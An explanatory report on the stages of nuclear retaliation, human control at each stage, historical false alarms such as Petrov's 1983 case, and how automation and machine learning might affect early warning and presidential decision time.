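# The Retaliatory Nuclear Firing Sequence and Human Involvement at Each Stage

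## The six stages and the ways a person can be involved in them

Nuclear retaliation is a state's use of nuclear weapons in response to a nuclear attack on itself or its allies. Nuclear deterrence depends on it, since an attacker who expects unacceptable damage in return has a strong reason to hold back, provided the retaliation would really come. The retaliatory firing sequence has six stages: threat detection, decision (choosing how to respond), command receipt (getting the order to the crews who hold the weapons), targeting (matching weapons to targets), launch, and engagement assessment (finding out what the weapons did). Machines have been used in several of these stages since the Cold War, and how much people still do varies by stage and country.

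The people, procedures, sensors and links that carry out the sequence are together called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The American system has over 250 components, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). They include warning satellites, radars, command posts on the ground and in the air, and the land lines and radios that reach silos, submarines and bombers. Separate programmes added these components over decades, without a single overall design. The system is meant to let the president make nuclear decisions, and the forces carry them out, while the country is under attack. Outsiders know much less about other countries' systems. China, for example, does not disclose how a warning would reach its leaders, according to *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*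 (Hruby and Miller, 2021).

A state can retaliate before or after the attacking warheads land. Launch under attack, which many writers call launch on warning, means firing after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads land, so it depends heavily on the sensors being right. Russian missiles would destroy their targets in the United States about thirty minutes after launch, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, so detection, decision and launch would all have to fit into that half hour. Ride-out means absorbing the attack and then responding with whatever forces, leaders and radio links remain. The state then has the explosions themselves as evidence, but it has to get an order through a damaged network. Successive American administrations have kept a launch-under-attack policy, even after the fall of the Soviet Union, according to War on the Rocks, and analysts still dispute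 whether the country's silo missiles need such a policy.

### What happens at each stage

*Threat detection* begins when an infrared satellite picks up the heat of a rising missile's plume. In the timeline of a Russian attack published by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), this happens about a minute after launch, and the data go straight to several American warning centres. By the fourth minute, teams at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and at U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, have to report their confidence in the threat as none, medium or high. They look for dual phenomenology, meaning that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar, agree about the same event. The stage produces an assessment of whether an attack is under way, how large it is and where it is heading. Detection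 can also fail, and Global Zero expects stealthy cruise missiles from submarines off the American coast to reach their targets unnoticed.

The *decision* is based on that assessment and a set of response options. In practically every nuclear-armed state, the authority to order nuclear use appears to rest with one head of state, as the historian Alex Wellerstein wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020). An American president hears from senior advisers, may consult allies if the crisis allows, and then chooses an option or decides not to respond.

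In the *command receipt* stage, the president's choice goes to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which sends the order to the forces. If the Pentagon is destroyed, a STRATCOM centre in Nebraska or specially equipped aircraft can send it instead. The crews then check whether the message is genuine. By the end of the stage, a crew has a valid order, has received nothing, or has received a message it does not believe.

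In *targeting*, military planners use presidential guidance and intelligence about the adversary to match particular weapons to particular targets. They produce a plan that a president can order and a crew can execute.

At *launch*, crews in missile control centres, submarines and bombers receive a valid order and an assigned target, and carry out the steps that release the weapon. An E-6B aircraft can also fire Minuteman III missiles from the air, as a backup to the ground control centres. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, although a bomber can still turn back before it releases its weapons.

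In *engagement assessment*, planners, operators and intelligence staff use whatever sensors and intelligence sources survive to work out which targets the weapons hit, how well those targets still function and what else the explosions destroyed. They report back to the commanders and the president, who decide whether to strike again or stop.

### The official lists

The six-stage sequence is an analytical tool, and the American government divides the process differently. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of an official U.S. Department of Defense handbook, lists five NC3 functions. Cortino and Murphy describe each one. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information on friendly and hostile forces. Planning means developing and changing the plans for nuclear use. Decision-making includes the review and consultation that come before an order. Force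 direction covers executing, terminating and disabling nuclear weapons. Force management means assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

Armed forces also have a targeting cycle for conventional strikes. It runs from a commander's objectives, through the choice of targets and weapons, to the strike and an assessment that informs the next cycle. A 2005 draft of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-12* brought that cycle into nuclear doctrine, and the Defense Department's account of nuclear planning follows much the same steps.

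| Stage of the firing sequence | Nearest NC3 function | Nearest step in American nuclear planning |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection | Situation monitoring | None |
| Decision | Decision-making | Decision conferencing |
| Command receipt | Force direction | No step of its own |
| Targeting | Planning | Target development, weaponeering, force planning |
| Launch | Force direction | Force execution |
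| Engagement assessment | Situation monitoring, in part | Battle damage assessment |

The differences between these frameworks matter more than the similarities. None of the five functions is devoted to assessing a strike's effects. They also include command receipt and launch within force direction, which obscures the point at which a crew can doubt an order. The targeting cycle does end in assessment, but it doesn't account for false alarms, because a commander who uses it chooses when to strike rather than responding to a warning of an attack. The six stages omit force management, even though a badly trained crew or a neglected radio can ruin a response long before anyone attacks. They also have no separate stage for ending a war, which force direction explicitly covers.

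### Why the order is loose

The stages can overlap rather than follow a strict timetable. Cortino and Murphy warn that even the official functions will "blur together" in a crisis, as people rush and try to reconcile conflicting reports. Sensors keep collecting data while the president deliberates, so the evidence for a warning can grow stronger or collapse before the president decides.

Targeting is the plainest exception. It stands fourth because a weapon needs a target before it flies, yet planners choose most targets years before any warning. STRATCOM and the regional commands nominate facilities. Engineers then model how each structure would respond to a range of explosive yields and reduce the result to a vulnerability number, which the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps in a database. Planners use it to select weapons and aim points, and they score the result by its damage expectancy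 (DE), the probability of achieving at least the damage they want. The U.S. Department of Defense calculates it in two steps:

PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

DE = PA × PD

WSR is the reliability of the weapon system. PLS is its prelaunch survivability, the chance that it survives an enemy strike, and PTP is the chance that it penetrates the defences. The product of these three is the probability of arrival, PA. PD is the probability that a weapon that arrives and detonates does the required damage.

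Some invented figures show how this ties targeting to the rest of the sequence. Suppose that WSR is 0.9, that the target has no defences (PTP = 1) and that PD is 0.9. A missile that is certain to survive until launch then has a damage expectancy of 0.81. If an enemy strike would destroy half the silos first, the figure for a missile chosen in advance falls to about 0.41. The higher figure applies if the state launches under attack, and the lower one if it rides the attack out. Planners therefore have to assume, years in advance, when the president would order a launch. They can compensate for a low figure by layering, which means assigning more than one weapon to a target, but that leaves fewer weapons for other targets.

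The end of the sequence is just as loosely defined. Staff judge the damage against criteria that planners set beforehand, and if a target survived, whether to hit it again is a new decision. The first and last stages also share a single STRATCOM instruction, which covers both missile warning and the detection of nuclear explosions (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*).

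### In, on and out of the loop

People discussing automation in nuclear forces usually ask whether there is a "human in the loop". All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have made some promise of human control, but governments have not agreed on what the phrase requires, as the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* makes clear. The closest thing to an agreed definition is one that the Pentagon adopted in 2012 for weapons in general, under which a system has a human in the loop if it needs an operator to select specific targets and authorise the attack on them. This definition works well enough for launch, but it is not much help with threat detection or engagement assessment, because those stages don't involve attacking a target.

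The idea is easier to apply one stage at a time. A person is in the loop at a stage if the system cannot act there until the person does. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person supervises and can stop it. People are out of the loop if the system acts and no person can intervene in time. A supervisor who has a stop button but only four seconds to understand the situation is, in practice, out of the loop.

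The handling of a missile warning shows the difference. When a satellite registers a possible launch, analysts at NORAD check the signal against radar and validate the calculated trajectory. They pass the warning to military and political leaders only if they believe the threat is real, so a person is in the loop. In Russia, according to Hruby and Miller, an automated warning goes to the leadership while a human operator reports through a separate channel and can argue that the system should not transmit the warning any further. This is close to having a person on the loop, but a weak version, because the operator can only argue for blocking the alert. A state could take people out of this step altogether by letting sensor warnings reach its leaders, or raise the alert level of its forces, with nobody able to stop them.

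These arrangements can change. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the American command responsible for defending the homeland, told Congress that missile detection should move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to take advantage of the speed of machines. A country could make this change to detection and still leave the decision to launch entirely to its president, so a general statement that "a human is in the loop" means little unless we know which stage it refers to.

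### Supplementing a person and replacing one

The three loop positions describe who can start or stop an action, but not how much of the judgement the person still exercises. A second distinction, between supplementing and replacing a person, helps with that. A machine supplements a person when it speeds up or checks work that the person still does, and replaces the person when it does the work instead. American warning staff use automated displays of missile events and then confirm the events by voice with the sensor sites, so the display supplements the staff. If they stopped making the calls and just forwarded what was on the screen, the machine would have replaced them in confirming events, even though they were still at their posts.

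Something like this happened in 2003, when American crews operating the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes how the operators were in the loop and had the final say on firing, but trusted the automated radar's output, which was wrong. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence or judgement should count against it. Participants in flight simulator experiments behaved similarly when given a very good but imperfect automated system. They missed problems it did not flag, and they followed it when it contradicted their training.

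People can also make the opposite mistake and refuse to rely on a machine that does the job better than they do. So whether a person or a machine performs a stage does not by itself determine how safe it is. Horowitz and colleagues see uses for automation in processing warning data faster, passing on orders faithfully and giving leaders more time to think. Even full automation would involve human decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that somebody would have to design an automatic launch system, switch it on and, if the system allowed it, choose not to override it. Automation moves the human choice earlier, when the people making it know less about the crisis to come.

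### Fixed rules and learned patterns

Automation here means a machine doing a task that a person did or could do, and it can be built in two very different ways. Rule-based systems follow if-then instructions that people have written. Aircraft autopilots and nuclear power plant controls work this way. Nuclear forces have used such systems for decades in early warning, in the rapid retargeting of missiles and in Perimetr, the Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation if the leadership was dead. Rule-based systems are dependable in conditions their designers foresaw but can fail abruptly in others, because no rule applies.

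A machine learning system infers patterns from training data and gives probabilistic answers. It can find relationships that nobody knew how to write as rules, which makes it attractive for sifting satellite images or radar returns. But its users may be unable to work out why it gave a particular answer, and an adversary can tamper with its training data or feed it signals designed to deceive it.

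Horowitz and colleagues concluded in 2019 that machine learning was not mature enough to operate independently of human control in nuclear operations. The technology has advanced a great deal since, so that conclusion may be out of date. But one difficulty, the shortage of training data, has little to do with how sophisticated the software is, and Schwartz and Horowitz were still raising it in 2026. Nobody has data from a large nuclear attack, and real early warning failures are rare, so developers would have to simulate many of the examples. A system trained on simulations learns any mistakes their designers made about how an attack would look. A rule-based system can also contain bad assumptions, but an inspector can at least read its rules.

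### Always and never

Any arrangement of people and machines in the firing sequence must ensure that the weapons always fire when a valid order arrives and never fire without one. Specialists call this the always/never requirement. The two demands conflict, because every extra lock, check or second signature that guards against an unauthorised launch can also stop an authorised one. Scott Sagan, who studied accidents in nuclear organisations, thought it effectively impossible to satisfy both completely.

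Automation can help ensure that nuclear weapons always fire when ordered, for example by relaying orders over a damaged network. But software can be hacked or malfunction, which makes it harder to ensure that the weapons never fire by accident or without authorization. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt whether their forces would survive a first strike to accept more automation, and more of its risks, than states that feel secure.

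Outsiders can't easily tell how well any country meets the two demands. The American military regularly tests the "always" demand, for instance with simulated electronic launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year. But the results are secret, and the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* treats the overall probability that the forces would carry out an order as unknown.

The requirement does not rule out a disastrous launch based on a false warning. If a president believes the warning and orders a launch, the order is valid. If the crews obey, both demands are met, because the weapons have fired on a valid order and nobody has fired without authority. The only safeguards against this are in threat detection and in the decision itself.

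## Threat detection and the Soviet false alarm of 1983

The best-known false alarm of the nuclear age began shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting American missile launches. Oko's satellites sensed the infrared glow of rocket engines, and a computer identified which signals counted as launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. Tensions were high because the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. A siren sounded, and a large red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer had registered a missile launch from the United States, and it soon registered four more.

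Nobody had launched a missile. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds at an angle that lined up with the satellites, and the software misidentified the glare as engine plumes. Petrov, who knew none of this, looked at the screen for a few seconds, then called the higher command post and reported a false alarm.

Petrov made an informed guess that the alarm was false, mainly because the system reported only five missiles. An American first strike would presumably have used hundreds to destroy as much of the Soviet arsenal as possible, and five would only have invited retaliation. He also said later that he distrusted the new system and that the ground radars showed nothing. The radar evidence was weak in those first minutes, because missiles from the American interior would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon.

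### Whether Petrov prevented a war

Petrov became known as "the man who saved the world from nuclear war". The usual claim is that a different report from him would have led to a Soviet launch. That is true only if the warning would have gone no further unless he passed it on, and if Soviet leaders were ready to fire on a satellite warning alone.

Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, disputes both points. He writes that once the computer had classified a signal as a launch, the alarm went up the chain of command automatically. When Petrov called his superiors, he was telling them not to believe an alarm that was already on its way to them. The encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* quotes Podvig as counting "at least three assessment and decision-making layers" above the satellite operators. These were the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and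 the General Staff, and he is certain that one of them would have recognised the alarm as false.

Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union planned mainly to ride out an attack. During the 1980s it was developing the ability to launch under attack, but even then, in his account, commanders would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Until that point, the General Staff could at most have issued a preliminary command, which would have prepared the forces to retaliate without launching any weapons.

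Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command who campaigned for disarmament, disagreed. He thought Soviet leaders would have chosen to retaliate if they had been told that an attack was under way and had a couple of minutes to decide. Podvig has the better case about Petrov, because he describes the actual steps between the satellite centre and a launch, while Blair begins with leaders who have already received a convincing warning. Blair's point still applies to any false alarm that reaches leaders and convinces them, and nobody knows what frightened leaders would have done with procedures they had never needed before.

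Petrov's call still mattered. Oko's designers took particular pride in leaving the assessment to computers, so it took some courage for a duty officer to tell his superiors that the computer was wrong. He advised them by telephone but was not in the loop, in the terms used for loop positions, because the alarm could travel without him.

### Three American false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, indicated a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The radar was picking up echoes from the rising Moon. Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, followed procedure and called Greenland to have someone check the radar (Scripps News, *That One Time The Moon Nearly Sparked Nuclear War*). A Soviet attack also made little sense that day because Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev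 was in New York.

Accounts differ on how serious the episode was. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent and an engineer woken by a telephone call about the signals. But staff quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. The 99.9 percent figure can only have measured how well the echoes fitted an attack compared with the other possibilities that the designers had considered, which did not include the Moon.

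On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, all falsely showed a Soviet attack. The National Security Archive explains that the alarm came not from a sensor but from software that simulated an attack for a test of NORAD's computers. The simulation had somehow reached the live warning display, and NORAD could never reproduce the failure. Newspapers wrongly reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. NORAD's officers thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false, and the other warning systems showed no launches. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had been refused the money.

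In June 1980 the fault was in the equipment that sent NORAD's analysis to the other command posts. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent them messages in the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip, worth less than fifty cents, randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. According to Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), the SAC display showed two submarine-launched missiles on 3 June, and eighteen seconds later it showed many more. The duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

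Staff at SAC and the Pentagon also had displays that took data straight from the satellites and from the radars that watch for submarine missiles, and these showed no attack. The numbers on the faulty displays followed no sensible pattern and differed between command posts. Everyone concluded within minutes that those numbers were wrong.

They still took about half an hour to end the alert. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs the night from declassified documents, puts NORAD's first "all clear" about three minutes after the alarm began. Twenty-one minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer escalated to a conference that brings in more senior commanders. This triggered another checklist, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault. False missiles reappeared on the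 screens, and SAC sent its crews back to their aircraft.

Hart and Goldwater judged that the system had worked, because people had recognised the error and prevented any irrevocable step. The 2023 reconstruction is more critical, because the operators' checklists had no entry for a display that nobody trusted. Both readings fit the evidence. People stopped the false warning from causing a disaster, but their procedures kept the alert going after they had stopped believing it. The senators also asked whether staff would have recognised a real attack in time if stray data had come just before it.

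| False alarm | What failed | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1960, moonrise | The interpretation of real radar echoes | A check of the radar |
| 1979, simulated attack | The separation between a test and the live display | Other warning systems, which showed no launches |
| 1980, faulty chip | The equipment that sent out NORAD's analysis | Direct sensor displays and implausible numbers |
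| 1983, Oko | The interpretation of real infrared signals | Petrov's judgement about the size of the attack |

The rule of dual phenomenology is a good defence against errors like those of 1960 and 1983. A radar echo from the moon will not also register as a missile plume on an infrared satellite. But the rule could not have prevented the errors of 1979 and 1980, which entered the system after the sensor stage. In those cases, it helped that staff could compare the processed warning with data that had reached them by another route.

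The Pentagon's fixes in 1980 followed that logic. It gave NORAD's staff a display of what their own equipment was sending out, which they had not been able to see before. It also gave the routine line check its own format, with no field for missile numbers. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first.

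### How a warning is assessed today

The United States has not published its current procedures in full. The most detailed public source is a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, SI 534-16. The Nautilus Institute obtained a redacted copy, which Hayes analysed. Newer rules may have replaced parts of it, but the overall design has probably changed less than the equipment.

The process starts with infrared satellites. A control station in Colorado combines their data into reports of possible launches. The instruction defines this step, detection, as picking out an event such as a launch from background "noise", which includes the aurora and solar glare. Operators can adjust the system's sensitivity, but they can't remove all false reports without missing real launches. The next step, discrimination, is deciding whether the missile threatens the United States, its forces or its allies, based on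 features such as its location and direction.

Radars then search for the missile. The instruction lists sites in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain, along with an older radar designed to characterise an attack. They can confirm that an object is flying where the satellite data would put it, and measure its path more precisely. This cross-check is more available in some areas than in others. The military rates each type of sensor green if it covers at least 75 percent of a threat area, yellow if it covers at least 25 but less than 75 percent, and red if it covers less than 25 percent.

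A team in NORAD's command centre correlates the reports and makes a recommendation to the commander, who assesses whether North America is under attack. Computers or people speaking over voice lines can pass the results on. If the data links or the command centre's computers fail, sensor crews read out their data in a fixed format.

Threat detection ends with a judgement about whether to believe the warning. The released text of SI 534-16 does not contain Global Zero's scale of none, medium and high confidence. It does refer to events that commanders have assessed as "YES", and NORAD's records from June 1980 include a formal "NO". The instruction repeatedly requires warning information to be "unambiguous". Hayes thinks this is unrealistic, and the false alarms support his view. A graded assessment represents mixed evidence more accurately, but a president would need to know what "medium"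 means in practice.

The same satellites also warn American forces overseas of shorter-range missiles. For these warnings, the military deliberately accepts more false reports in exchange for speed. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a report. During a crisis or war, when a false report would be most dangerous, the site commander can weaken this human check by requiring only one action.

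In the Russian arrangement that Hruby and Miller describe, the duty officer can only object to an automatic warning, which is much the same position Petrov was in. NORAD's power to hold a warning back gives its staff a chance to stop a false alarm before it reaches a leader, but they could also delay or wrongly dismiss a real warning. The Russian arrangement reduces that risk, but the leader may have to choose between a machine's warning and an officer's doubts.

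### How much one alarm should count

Warning staff need to know how likely an attack is once an alarm has sounded, which is a different question from how reliable the sensor is. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in a million, that a sensor detects 99 percent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. In a billion such days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also produce about a million false alarms. So when an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is 990 in roughly 1,001,000, or about 0.1 percent.

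If a second sensor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, both will detect about 980 of the real attacks, but only about 1,000 false alarms will appear on both. When both sensors signal an attack, the chance that it is real is then about 50 percent.

If the added sensor instead repeats the first one's error 10 percent of the time, about 100,000 false alarms appear on both sensors, against the same 980 attacks. When both sensors report an attack, the chance that it is real is then about 1 percent. This modest overlap in errors removes most of the extra sensor's value.

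Suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000 per day while the sensors stay the same.

| Evidence (illustrative figures) | Chance of a real attack on an ordinary day | Chance of a real attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, 10% of errors repeated | 1% | 91% |

One alarm in the crisis is as convincing as two independent alarms on the ordinary day. This is reasonable if the danger really has risen a thousandfold, but nobody can measure the increase. An officer who overestimates it will believe false alarms too easily. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, as more missiles fly and adversaries interfere with sensors. The percentages in the right-hand column would then be too high.

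The false-alarm rate in the example isn't especially pessimistic either. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, roughly two a week. Four of these events led to the more senior threat assessment conference, about one every 137 days. One was the simulated attack, one was the faulty chip, another was a falling rocket body that looked like a submarine missile on radar, and another was a real Soviet launch of four missiles during troop training. The military assistant William Odom, woken at four in the morning about the rocket-body alarm, called the experience "chilling", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

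Petrov's reasoning fits the same framework. An alarm that shows five missiles is weaker evidence of an attack than one that shows hundreds, because few real attacks would begin with so few. If only 1 attack in 100 began that way, while false alarms often showed a handful of missiles, the alarm would lose most of its value as evidence. But this reasoning depends on knowing how the enemy would attack. A country that expected a small opening strike against its leaders could not dismiss five missiles so easily.

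The calculation applies directly to software that combines data from several sensors, such as a satellite, a radar and a commercial imaging system, and displays one high confidence figure. If the software treats the sensors' errors as independent when they aren't, that figure will be far too high. The errors can overlap because the sensors respond to the same natural event, because one program processes all their data, or because the developers trained the software on the same faulty simulation. Designers would have to estimate how often the errors coincide, and they have very few real cases to learn from. It would also be unwise to show staff only the combined result, because the separate displays exposed the error in 1980.

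### What machine learning could add

The simplest use of AI is data fusion, combining different sources into one assessment. Software could compare a new infrared signal with signals from earlier launches at the same place, or check it against intelligence reports, faster than an analyst could. It could also look for patterns that point to a failing sensor. Hruby and Miller think that using AI this way with today's satellites and radars would probably make nuclear war less likely, if its users manage the risks. Leaders might get a more accurate warning and more time.

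The case for automation is stronger for hypersonic missiles. A ballistic missile follows a fairly predictable arc once its engine stops, but a hypersonic glider can manoeuvre and flies low enough that ground radars detect it later. A proposed network of 24 satellites could keep at least two sensors on a missile throughout the middle of its flight. This would produce a great deal of data, and a trained system could compare the observed path with the ways that known missile types can fly, then predict the likely targets. Its predictions would improve with longer tracking, but every extra minute would leave the president with less time.

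Training data is especially scarce for hypersonic missiles, because developers have few test flights to work with and would have to rely on models of how the missiles fly. Warning might also come to rely entirely on satellites. Different types of space sensor could still provide dual phenomenology, as Hruby and Miller suggest. Two infrared satellites that detect the same plume from different angles would help to locate the missile, but they would be a weaker check than a satellite and a radar.

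Machine learning could also search satellite images for signs that a country is preparing to launch missiles, particularly mobile ones, which crews move to keep hidden. If analysts had already seen preparations at a site, an infrared signal from the same place could trigger a warning before radar confirmed it. Leaders could begin to deliberate, and later data could correct the initial assessment.

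This idea has a serious weakness, because crews also prepare missiles before tests and exercises, which end in real launches with real plumes. The Soviet training launch of March 1980 would probably have looked like an attack to a system that relied only on preparations and heat. An exercise differs from an attack mostly in where the missiles are going, and radar provides much of that evidence.

Detecting launches in advance could also change how other countries behave, including when they decide to launch. China and North Korea depend heavily on mobile missiles to survive a first strike. If they believed an adversary could find those missiles, they might build more of them or plan to fire sooner. The United States would see better tracking of hypersonic missiles as a way to gain warning time, but Russia would probably see it as a step towards shooting them down.

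An adversary could also deceive a warning system with false signals that hide a launch, and a third party could fake signs of an attack. Older warning systems can be deceived too, but their operators can often trace a warning to a particular sensor or rule. In 1980 SAC could call NORAD and ask what its sensors showed. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* suggests imagining that the faulty number on the screen was instead an assessment from a sophisticated AI program. The call would help much less if nobody at NORAD knew how the program had reached its answer.

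### A human on the loop in missile detection

General O'Shaughnessy's call in 2020 for a human on the loop could mean different things in practice. Some detection steps already run faster than people can follow, and no analyst inspects every infrared signal before the software filters it. Having people supervise that filtering without approving each result would be a small change.

Applying the same idea to NORAD's final assessment would be a much larger change. A machine's warning would go to the leadership unless a supervisor stopped it, which would bring the American arrangement closer to the Russian one. The supervisor would need time to notice an error, an independent source of data to check it against, and enough confidence to overrule the machine. Automation bias makes that confidence hard to guarantee. Hruby and Miller also warn that people may not have time to work out an independent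 answer.

In June 1980 NORAD's staff took about three minutes to declare that there was no attack. A machine that sent out its warning immediately would have saved those three minutes in a real attack, but in this case it would have sent the president a false warning. Machines are probably better used to speed up gathering and comparing the evidence, with a person still deciding whether it amounts to an attack.

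Little is publicly known about how far any country has gone in using AI for early warning. Hruby and Miller reported in 2021 that NORAD was working with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, on a system called Pathfinder to combine military, commercial and government sensor data for early warning. They also found signs that China, which then relied only on ground-based sensors, might use machine learning in early warning. In 2026 Hayes wrote that AI applications "no doubt" supplement the American system, but this is an assumption about classified equipment. Neither source documents a machine-learning system that can issue or suppress a strategic missile warning without a person's approval.

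## The decision under the American launch-under-attack timeline

If warning staff report an attack with enough confidence, the president has to decide how to respond, and under launch under attack the decision must come before the warheads land. Bruce Blair, the nuclear command expert who disagreed with Podvig about 1983, worked out how many minutes that would leave in a timeline of a Russian attack published by Global Zero, *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019). He had served as a Minuteman launch officer in Montana during the Cold War and later spoke at length with generals who had held senior nuclear posts. The timeline is his own reconstruction, not an official document, and he changed some details a few months later in *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020).

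### From the Russian launch to the American strike

The timeline assumes that Russia fires only land-based intercontinental missiles.

| Minutes after launch | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missile plumes | Threat detection |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence in the threat | Threat detection |
| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach | Decision |
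| 9–10 | An officer briefs the president | Decision |
| 10–15 | Radars detect the missiles in mid-flight | Threat detection |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | Decision |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice, and the Pentagon checks the president's identity | Decision |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon writes and sends the order | Command receipt |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, then target and unlock the silo missiles | Command receipt, targeting, launch |
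| 22–27 | The silo missiles fire | Launch |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States | None |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire | Launch |
| 50–60 | American missile warheads strike Russia | None |

American bombers would attack 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. The timeline has no entry for engagement assessment.

An officer has one minute to brief the president on the threat, the response options and their consequences, mainly civilian casualties in Russia. Blair, who had studied the system for decades, was unsure whose advice the president would hear first. In 2019 he named the commander of STRATCOM as the briefer, and in 2020 he named the officer in charge of the Pentagon's command centre, a one-star general or a colonel. He also thought that a STRATCOM commander on good terms with the president might ring the president's mobile phone.

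The president begins to deliberate at minute 10, but the radars may not detect the missiles until minute 15. The president could therefore be weighing retaliation on satellite evidence alone for up to five of the seven minutes.

The time pressure comes mostly from the silo missiles. They launch over five minutes, and the last of them launch just as the first Russian warheads arrive. The submarines start firing only after that, and those at sea could wait much longer, because Russia would have to find them before destroying them.

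Other published estimates differ by several minutes. In Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, as summarised in Dagens' *What happens in the first minutes after a nuclear missile launch*, the president hears of the launch after about three minutes, and radar confirms it after eight or nine. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who think the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. According to Blair, Ronald Reagan put the time at six minutes. *Launch Under Attack* (Kemp and Montoya, War on the Rocks, 2023) gives a range of zero to 20 minutes, depending on where the missiles come from.

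### The time budget

Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about a simple subtraction:

decision time = time to first impact − warning and briefing − sending and carrying out the order

In Blair's timeline, the first warheads land at minute 27. Warning, notification and briefing take the first 10 minutes. Another 10 are needed to check the president's identity, send the order, let the crews prepare and fire the five-minute salvo. That leaves the president 7 minutes to decide.

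*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) gives a different figure for the last step. It reports that planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch sequence, which left 25 minutes of a 30-minute flight for everything else. If warning and briefing still take 10 minutes, the president has 15 to decide.

Blair estimates that a missile launched from a submarine close to the coast would arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. The table shows the same subtraction for this flight time.

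| Attack | Time to first impact | Warning and briefing | Order and launch | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile, Blair's figures | 27 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Land-based missile, five-minute launch sequence | 30 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Submarine missile, 15-minute flight | 15 | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| Submarine missile, 15-minute flight, five-minute launch sequence | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Submarine missile, 10-minute flight | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

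A negative number means that warheads land before the last silo missile launches, even if the president decides instantly. Staff could cut the conference call and the briefing, but the president would then decide with almost no advice. Stealthy cruise missiles from submarines could leave no time to decide. Russia could also attack Washington from submarines and the silos with land-based missiles. There would still be time to launch the silo missiles, but the president might not be alive to give the order.

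The timeline also leaves no extra time to resolve doubts about a warning. Blair writes that in the two most frightening false alarms, warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the allowed three, and lost their jobs for it. He does not say which alarms he means, and his figure does not match the three minutes that NORAD took in June 1980. But if a real assessment ran five minutes over, the president would have two minutes instead of seven.

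### Who would get the minutes that automation saves

Suppose software cuts three minutes from the assessment and the conference call, so that the president hears the briefing at minute 7 instead of minute 10. If the deadline for a decision stays at minute 17, the president has ten minutes instead of seven. But commanders could move the deadline to minute 14, so that the silo missiles are well clear before the first explosion. The president would then still have seven minutes, and the three minutes saved would only add to the missiles' safety margin.

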